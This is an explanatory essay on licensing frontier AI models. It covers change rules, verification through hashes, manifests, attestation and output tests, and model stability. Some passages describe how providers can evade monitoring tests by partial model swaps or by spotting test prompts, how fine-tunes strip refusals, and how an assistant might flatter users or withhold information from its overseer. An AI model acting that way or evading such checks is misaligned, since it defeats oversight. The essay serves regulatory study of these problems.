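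If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model under the bill, the emergency order would by default also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and new models trained largely on the original's outputs. A developer should not be able to escape a suspension by compressing the weights. But an approval should not automatically extend to changed versions, since compression, for example, can weaken a model's refusals.

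The bill has sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of them had reached the House floor.

The EU uses different tests for systems and models. For a high-risk system, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count, much as under an FDA plan, and this also applies to systems that continue to learn in use.

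Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens would be 500,000 times smaller than that, yet far smaller ones can remove a model's refusals. The threshold helps to identify who has done enough work to take on a model developer's duties, but it doesn't test whether the model is still safe.

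Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes a test based on results. A developer would have to publish a new system card when it deploys a model for general access that is materially more capable, in any of the four risk categories, than any model it has deployed before. It would also have to publish one if the new model's safeguards for one of those risks are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater capability. The test applies whether the difference comes from the weights, a classifier or something else.

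Results are a better guide to danger than the amount of computing or the kind of change, but the developer must test a change to know whether the rule applies, and the framework does not define "materially". A series of small improvements could also avoid the rule, because it applies only when a new model is materially better than the best one already deployed, and that standard rises with every release. Anthropic would partly compensate by publishing a risk report at least every six months that discusses material changes in ability. The duty is also limited to general access, so a version with weaker safeguards for selected partners would not need a new card.

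### Six changes to one assistant

Suppose a developer sells an accounting assistant built on its own frontier model, which is good at hacking but refuses to help attackers. The model was trained with enough computing power for both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework to apply. The developer now plans six changes. The first three columns of answers show whether, on a strict reading, each change alters the artifact that an approval names. The last two show whether the developer would have to publish a new report, since neither of those tests requires permission.

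| Change | Weights alone | Weights, prompt and safeguards | Deployed system | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the weights to 4 bits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Only if safeguards become materially weaker |
| Give the system prompt a friendlier tone | No | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Loosen the classifier, so that it blocks 85% of ambiguous hacking requests instead of 98% | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
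| Let the assistant run code that it writes | No | No | Yes | Probably | If its abilities become materially greater |
| Fine-tune the model on 5,000 accounting examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Only if safeguards become materially weaker |
| Publish the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers differ most over publishing the weights. Publishing them doesn't change the file, so an approval of the weights alone remains valid, even though downloaded copies lack the developer's classifiers. That is acceptable if the regulator approved the weights under the worst-case rule, which gives no credit for safeguards. Otherwise the approval would cover a release that the regulator never considered.

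Compression and fine-tuning produce nearly the reverse result. Both alter every approval because they create a new weights file, but under the FRONTIER Act they probably don't change how the developer deploys the model. Under Anthropic's test, the answer depends on how the model's refusals change. Compression and harmless fine-tuning affect refusals unpredictably, so the developer should have to run safety tests before relying on a "no" answer.

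The ability to run code is the kind of new feature that the House bill mentions. Adding it does not change the weights, prompt or safeguards, so if the approval covered only those three, the developer would not need a new one unless the approval also limited the model's tools. Running code can make the model much better at hacking. Whether Anthropic's test applies would depend on whether the developer measured the model's hacking ability with the new tool or only repeated its tests of the model without tools.

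The bill is ambiguous about the looser classifier, which a developer could call a filter adjustment and a regulator could call a significant change in deployment. Anthropic's test gives a clearer answer because it refers directly to safeguards. The friendlier prompt alters two of the artifacts but has little to do with catastrophic risk, so neither legal test is likely to apply, even though a few lines in a prompt can cause other kinds of serious trouble, as happened with Grok.

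### A change rule for an AI approval

None of these tests would work well alone. Comparing files is quick and objective, but it treats a corrected typo like a new model. Measuring results is closer to what regulators care about, but it can miss anything nobody thought to measure. Regulators could compare files to make sure every change is recorded, then use each change's expected effects to decide how much review it needs.

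The developer could make changes that the approval already allows, such as tightening a classifier or correcting the prompt, after rerunning any tests the approval specifies. It could also retrain or compress the model under a plan like the FDA's if the new version passed the agreed tests. The developer would need a new approval if a change fell outside the plan, failed one of its tests or invalidated an assumption behind the original decision. Whatever the test results, it would also need one to publish the weights, give the product a new kind of access or authority, or offer it for a new purpose.

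The company making the change would normally classify it, because no agency could review every prompt edit. The regulator could require a short written reason for each decision, as the NRC does, and check a random sample to discourage companies from calling everything minor. It could also fine a company that hid a change or moved it to a lower category without good grounds. The company could make an urgent repair before reporting it, provided that it reported the repair within a day and the repair only added restrictions.

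Under this rule, the developer would need a new approval before letting the accounting assistant run code or before publishing its weights. The looser classifier would also need a new approval if it fell below the approved minimum. The developer could release the compressed and fine-tuned versions under the plan if they passed the same safety tests as the approved model. For the friendlier prompt, the developer would only need to record the change and rerun the tests. If the fine-tuned version began to flatter customers and approve doubtful expenses, the developer could restore the old weights the same day.

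## How can a regulator check that the running system is the approved one?

Before an aircraft gets its airworthiness certificate, an inspector can open a panel and compare the parts with the drawings, but people who use an AI service see only the text it returns. The operator could swap the weights, edit the prompt or switch off a classifier, and most answers would look much the same. To check that the running system is the approved one, a regulator needs some combination of file fingerprints, signed parts lists, evidence from the hardware, tests of the answers and company records.

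### Fingerprints and parts lists

A cryptographic hash serves as a fingerprint for a weights file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is practically conclusive evidence that two files are identical.

The test can be too strict, because saving the same numbers in another file format or splitting them into several files changes the hashes without changing the model. The approval therefore has to list a hash for each permitted package. A bigger weakness is that the hash only identifies a file on a disk. A company could show an inspector the approved file and run a different one for its customers.

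A manifest extends the method to a whole configuration. It lists every part with its hash or version, and the regulator signs it digitally so that anyone can detect a later edit to the list. For the payroll assistant it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Part | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Weights | Version 3, hash 9c41…e7 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.5, at most 10 million tokens per task |
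| System prompt | Version 12, hash 5b08…a2 |
| Output classifier | Version 7, hash d3f6…19 |
| Scaffolding | Release 4.1, hash 70ae…c5 |
| Tools | Code repository and test computer, no other access keys |

Suppose an employee changes one line of the prompt from "Never reveal salaries" to "Never reveal salaries to outsiders". The assistant may now tell any of the 12 engineers what a colleague earns. The prompt's hash no longer matches the manifest, but to detect the change, somebody has to hash the text the model receives. That text may differ from the published prompt, as it did for Grok in July 2025.

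The manifest's entry for tools is weaker because the code repository runs on another company's servers. It can include the repository's address and the assistant's permissions, but not a hash of the repository's software.

### Cars, voting machines and slot machines

Other regulators already check certified software in the field. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, covers software updates in vehicles. A carmaker can give the software behind each type approval an identifier called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the relevant regulation, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions under each identifier, with data for checking their integrity. If an update requires a new or extended type approval, the carmaker must change the identifier. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard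 port in the car and look up the approval.

A car could carry the right identifier but run the wrong software, so the regulation also requires carmakers to protect the identifier from tampering and to have a process for confirming that the installed versions match it. Authorities assess these processes and certify them for up to three years.

Voting machines get a more direct check. In the US federal certification program, an accredited laboratory builds the final software from the source code it has reviewed and records the hashes. Election officials can later hash the files on their own machines and compare. Slot machine inspectors do much the same on the casino floor. GLI-11, a widely used technical standard, requires slot machines to allow a check by an outside device, so that the check does not rely on the machine's own software. Inspectors also need oversight. In the 1990s Ronald Harris,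 whose job at Nevada's gaming regulator included looking for flaws in slot machine software, used his access to rig machines.

These schemes assume that an inspector can reach the machine, that its software stays the same between visits, and that the same software behaves the same way. All three assumptions fail for an AI service. It may run on thousands of servers in several countries, its operator can change it in minutes, and identical weights can give different answers to the same input.

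### Identical weights, different answers

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured this variation in September 2025. The researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the token with the highest score, but they still got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

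The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. In one test with the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the order makes the server slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

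*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips a model runs on can also change its answers significantly. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a tiny early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. An inspector therefore can't expect the same words when repeating a question.

Faults in the surrounding software can do more harm than rounding. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, and Anthropic traced the decline to three infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports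 that one bug kept the system from choosing the most likely tokens, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Anthropic serving Claude on three hardware platforms. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem as resolved on September 17.

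None of these explanations involves a change to the weights, so the weights' hash would probably have matched throughout. Checking against the payroll manifest would not have revealed the faults either, because it has no entry for the inference software, the program that runs the weights on the chips. A manifest needs to list that software, the permitted types of hardware and the rules for routing requests.

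### Evidence from the hardware

Some processors can produce evidence of what they have loaded. They do this with a trusted execution environment, a region of the chip and its memory that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure, called remote attestation. For an AI approval it would work like this:

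1. The chip hashes the code and data as they load into the protected region.
2. The regulator sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with an up-to-date manifest.

If the hash covers the weights, a match shows that this machine loaded the approved file, but not that a customer's request went to this machine rather than another. The service can fix this by encrypting requests so that only the attested machine can read them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes also running the safety tests inside the protected region and publishing the results in a public registry, where users could confirm that they were reaching the tested model.

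The slowdown from this protection seems tolerable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip with and without it. The protection reduced total output by about 3% when the chip was serving 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it was serving one. A frontier model spread over many chips might lose more.

Availability is the larger problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in September that Google sells protected virtual machines but does not offer this kind of attestation for its Gemini service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document nothing comparable. It estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting existing technology. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs further research before regulators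 can depend on it.

That caution is justified. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from up-to-date servers. The attack requires physical access, which the company under inspection often has because it controls the data center. Regulators would therefore have to combine attestation with site inspections.

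### Testing the answers

A regulator can also compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both and counted the positions at which two answers had the same character or token. They compared answers within each set and across the two sets:

gap = average match within the trusted set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match across the sets

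Identical models give a gap near zero. If two answers match in 12 positions on average when they come from the same set, but in only 9 when they come from different sets, the gap is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The researchers then calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) that offered four Llama models. They collected an average of 10 answers for each of 20 to 25 prompts, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints, or 35%, differed from the weights that Meta had published. Some were as far from Meta's version as a completely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all its endpoints passed.)

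Unofficial resellers may be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 24 endpoints from three resellers failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions when accessed through Google, and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, and the results cover only the period of the test.

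A dishonest provider can evade these tests. Cai and colleagues found that the 2024 test did no better than chance when a service used a compressed model for only 20% of requests. A service could also recognize test questions and use the approved model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

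A test can also wrongly flag an honest company. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran one Qwen model in nine configurations that a legitimate coding service might use, including one with reasoning switched off. When they compared the service with only the default configuration, their test wrongly flagged it in 68.6% of audits. When they accepted a match with any of the nine, the figure fell to 1.4%. Some of the legitimate changes altered the model's behavior more than replacing it with a 4-bit copy did.

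A trivial edit can cause a false alarm. In *AgentProv* (2026), a system message consisting of a single space made the 2024 test report a different model for three of five models. Of the 75 endpoints scanned in the same study, 44% departed from the developer's official conversation format, some by adding hidden system prompts. Output tests are therefore fair only if the certificate lists every permitted configuration.

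With such a list, newer tests do much better. Lu and colleagues' method kept false accusations acceptably low in all 18 experimental settings and caught nearly all substitutes, but it missed some blends of a model with its predecessor. *API-TAIL* (2026) looked for services that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, it caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while adapted versions of two older tests caught none in the main comparison. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an older Qwen release.

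All these tests need a trusted reference. Anyone can download one for an open-weight model. For closed models, Lu and colleagues used the developer's own service as the reference, which can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. To check the developer, a regulator needs its own copy of the weights or supervised access to a copy.

### Replaying answers and watching for changes

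A regulator with a trusted copy can use a stricter test. Sampling depends on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the company reveals the seed behind an answer. The checker then runs the approved weights on that answer, with that seed, to see whether they would have produced the same tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched when the company had followed the specification. The method distinguished 4-bit copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of an ordinary answer. It needs no special hardware and does not slow the service.

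Mathematical proofs could in principle replace the trusted copy, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 41 days of computing to prove a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

For routine monitoring, a regulator can use log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was under the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested a single token from 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and they estimated its cost at 14 cents a year per endpoint. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace supplied log probabilities, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new chips. When the researchers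 asked about suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply, but a regulator could require an answer.

### Logs and change records

The regulator would have to check the company's logs. For each request, these should record the manifest in force, the server, the full prompt, the classifiers' decisions and any fallback model. To make later tampering detectable, each entry can include a hash of the one before it, and the company can send the latest hash to the regulator every day. If someone then rewrote an old entry, the later hashes would no longer match.

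A company could still log something false in the first place, so inspectors could choose logged answers at random and replay them. If 1% of requests had gone to the wrong model and each replay were decisive, 300 replays would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one such request. The logs contain users' private text, so inspectors would need strict limits on what they may read and keep.

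Change records have a different weakness because they list only the changes a company meant to make. When users complained about Anthropic's coding product Claude Code in 2026, the company first pointed to two deliberate changes in its public list of updates. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company later blamed three engineering missteps. Inspectors should compare change records with measurements of the running service.

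### Who would notice the new salary rule?

These methods perform differently on the payroll assistant's edited prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a further test designed for prompts. It collects answers under a known prompt, compares their average meaning with that of the service's answers, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

| Method | Would it notice the edited line? |
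|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | No, because the weights are the same |
| Signed manifest | Yes, if someone hashes the prompt that the model receives |
| Hardware attestation | Only if the chip's measurement includes the prompt |
| Output test | Probably, if it asks about salaries, but a general test could miss it |
| Logs and change records | Yes, if they contain the full prompt and the company recorded it honestly |

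A regulator would still have to decide whether the change matters under its rules for new approvals.

### What regulators can verify now

If the approval covers only the weights, a regulator can identify the file exactly on any computer it can inspect. It can also get strong statistical evidence that a closed service is using that file, if the developer provides a reference copy and the seeds. It cannot yet get hardware evidence from the main public services of the largest US developers.

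If the approval covers the system prompt and safeguards, inspectors can hash the prompt and classifier files on site and compare the hashes with the logs. They can also send test requests from outside to check whether the safeguards still meet the required minimum. A company could still switch off a classifier for selected customers between inspections, and only accurate logs or attestation of the whole configuration would reveal it.

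A regulator can check the limits on a deployed system more easily than its parts. An inspector can rerun the test in which the bank rejects the payroll assistant's requests. But nobody can hash future web pages or a supplier's private software, so the regulator has to rely on logs of what they returned.

A regulator can check only some of the models that run on computers the developer doesn't own. If a commercial host offers an open-weight model, anyone can test it against the published file for a few dollars or less, though the host could change the model the next day. A developer that lets a cloud company host its closed model can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. If a person downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the regulator has no service to test and usually can't know that the copy exists.

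## Is an AI model stable enough to license at all?

Every method of checking a running system compares it with something fixed, and AI may offer nothing fixed enough. Approving something is useful only if it stays the same long enough for the test results to remain true and largely determines whether people get hurt. A weights file stays the same, but its effects depend on the prompt, safeguards, tools and users. The deployed system is what hurts people, but it may change before the regulator finishes testing it. A regulator can avoid this problem by approving limits that the system must stay within, but it is then arguably approving those limits rather than the AI model.

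Nobody can yet calculate how fine-tuning a model on 5,000 accounting examples will change which requests it refuses. Aircraft also change, but slowly, and engineers can calculate how a heavier galley will affect the floor beneath it.

### What drug approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the way governments approve medicines would suit frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. For medicines, this depends on several conditions. The product is an identifiable molecule, and the companies that make such products are few enough to monitor and would struggle to hide a clinical trial. Regulators also know most of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and have good statistics on them.

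Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Companies throughout the distribution chain can fine-tune a model or put it in new scaffolding, which may change its risks, so it is unclear when a changed version counts as a new model. But a separately trained model with almost the same design and data might not need to count as new.

An unclear product definition also weakens the evidence collected after approval. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If 30 of them report liver trouble, the agency has reason to investigate the drug. Thirty complaints about an AI model might come from 30 different combinations of version, prompt and tools, and the regulator couldn't easily tell whether they had a common cause.

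Carpenter and Ezell worry less about defining the product than about enforcement and, perhaps most of all, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Even with a perfectly defined weights file, testers would not know everything to test for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and people who test AI models can make the same kind of mistake. Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

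Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. The US system for medicines took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them only once they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn what to measure before they try to issue approvals. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting is dangerous because the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned enough.

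They observe that the law partly creates the unit that drug regulators approve, through categories such as "New Molecular Entity". This counts against the claim that AI has no suitable object for approval. The FDA also reviews manufacturing data and the proposed label, not just the molecule. Lawmakers could create a unit for AI in the same way, and it would be a good one if evidence about one copy reliably applied to the next.

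### Regulating the developer

Lawmakers could also regulate companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for any company that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on advanced AI research. The rules would cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including its security and internal controls.

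One argument is that laws identify dangerous models badly. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and math in 2024, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models also fell below that figure, which supports the argument. Counting operations is also difficult, because a law would have to specify whether to include, for example, failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

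Other risks would remain even if the law defined models perfectly. A spy could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system, without touching a model. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a powerful agent that lacks unpublished data on biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each might pass its own review, but an employee could then connect them.

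They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drug company's actions rarely make a medicine riskier after it ships, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison suits AI services that developers run on their own servers better than it suits open-weight models.

Some critics think laws based on how people use AI would cover too much. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the ad.

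Their proposal would largely avoid the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. They write that "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models". A company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to risk severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

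Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves discuss two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are too few frontier developers for this to go unnoticed. They admit they have no very good answer to the second, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies too small for the rules to cover. This problem has become more pressing since they wrote, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones.

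The proposal also works better for disclosure than for permission. A company that isn't sure whether an upgrade is "major" can report it with little effort. But if the company needs permission to release the upgrade, it has to know whether its existing permission covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would have to address many of the same issues about models, though they expect it to handle them better.

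### Weights that change in use

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Engineers can test a learned system before it flies and control later versions like other software, but a learning system needs assurance throughout its use. European guidance from the same year assumed a model that stays frozen after approval. The draft EUROCAE and SAE International standard also covers models trained before installation, so aviation has made progress mainly on learned systems, which are easier to assure.

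Today's commercial language models are mostly learned AI, because their weights stay fixed between releases. But suppose the hospital triage agent updated its weights every night from the nurses' decisions. If 500 hospitals each had their own copy, the agent would produce 182,500 new weights files a year. It could also reinforce its own mistakes, because it would learn from ratings that busy nurses had confirmed without checking as if they were correct.

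The developer could solve most of this by letting a second copy learn while the approved one served patients. Once a month the developer would test the second copy and, if it passed, put it into service under a change plan like the FDA's. Each version would stay fixed while in service. Hospitals would wait a few weeks for improvements, which seems a minor drawback.

Some products might need to learn faster, such as a defensive tool facing a new cyberattack. For these, an approval could cover only the starting weights, the update procedure, and the conditions that require a return to the last tested version. This would give much less assurance about how the product behaves on a given day.

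Continual learning would also make it harder to decide which models a law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether all the computing used to run such a model should count as training. If so, a popular model could cross a legal threshold just because many people used it.

### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can change its behavior without changing its weights. The payroll assistant's envelope required the scaffold to delete all notes at the end of each task. Suppose the business drops that rule, and the assistant records that one engineer always approves its fixes and doesn't want long explanations. Six months later, it may give her too little information to catch a mistake, even though its weights, prompt and tools still match the approval.

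Testing every possible memory is out of the question. If an assistant might or might not hold each of 50 notes, the number of combinations is:

2^50 ≈ 1.1 quadrillion

An assistant's memory is easier to control than weights that change as the model learns, because the notes it saves are usually ordinary text. An inspector can read them, copy them for a later test, or delete them to restore the assistant's original state. Testers can fill the memory with misleading notes, such as a false claim that the finance director has waived all approvals, and check whether the assistant stays within its limits. Limits that other software enforces should hold whatever the notes contain.

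A regulator could approve an agent with memory if the approval specified who may add notes to that memory, how long the notes last and what the agent may do based on them. Tests that start with an empty memory would not be enough for an agent that works for months.

### Versions that never leave the company

A company's own staff may use a powerful model long before any customer does. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of theft and misuse, but a thief could copy an unreleased model. They ask whether approval should extend to large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centers that hold the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, build its successor or monitor the company's cybersecurity. A hidden fault in the model could then damage other systems before the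 public knew the model existed.

Model versions made during development are especially hard to name. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and researchers may fine-tune several variants in a week and discard most of them. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, some dangerous abilities may be impossible to identify until training ends. The voluntary US framework doesn't help much with these versions, because officials have encouraged companies to submit models close to release.

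A regulator could instead set conditions on what staff may let an unreleased model do. The company might have to test any version, whatever it is called, before giving it access to the open internet or to the code that trains other models. Researchers could then keep making and discarding checkpoints without asking permission for each one.

### A bill that covers companies and models

The FRONTIER Act, the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, regulates developers but also lets the government stop a particular model. Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A developer's duties increase with its size, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

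| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new or substantially modified models, and on serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | A public safety framework, an annual audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
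| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending within 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The annual auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The verification organization judges whether that framework and the company's practices are good enough, and reports at least every six months. It also assesses models that the company uses only internally.

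The bill's registration requirement is its closest equivalent to a developer license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing. The filing lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its models.

The emergency powers are much more specific. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The order must name the model, describe the source of the risk and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary could limit the order to certain users or uses, or to times when specified safeguards are missing. For instance, the order could suspend a coding assistant only while its hacking classifier was off. Such an order would be much more precise than the Commerce Department's order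 of June 2026, which left lawyers arguing over what its two product names covered.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The summary also lists California's SB 53 among the state laws the bill is meant to displace.

According to Saxena, the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

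### Where the model comes back in

Even under this bill, regulating the developer still requires identifying the model. The verification organization (IVO) assesses a company, but the Commerce Department must revoke the organization's license if "models verified by the IVO" turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The organization's immunity from most lawsuits also depends on whether it had assessed the model in question. After a disaster, lawyers could therefore argue at length over whether an assessment from March covered a version from May.

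Incident reports have a similar gap. A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, but the bill requires the report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Commerce Department could ask for more by regulation, and it should include the version, safeguards, tools and any stored memory. Without those details, nobody could safely combine the reports, which is the problem Carpenter and Ezell describe.

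Suppose a developer runs 40 versions of a model, and one of them, connected to a new tool, helps someone attack a power company. If the incident report gives only the product's name, the Secretary has to suspend all 40 or guess which one was involved. If it identifies the exact configuration, the Secretary can suspend that one and investigate the others. The suspension order would also cover later versions made from the same weights, so it would work even if the model was trained further every night.

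Licensing the developer postpones the problem of defining the artifact. This helps somewhat, because identifying the version that caused an incident is easier than describing in advance every version a company may sell. But investigators can identify that version only if the company recorded what was running at the time.
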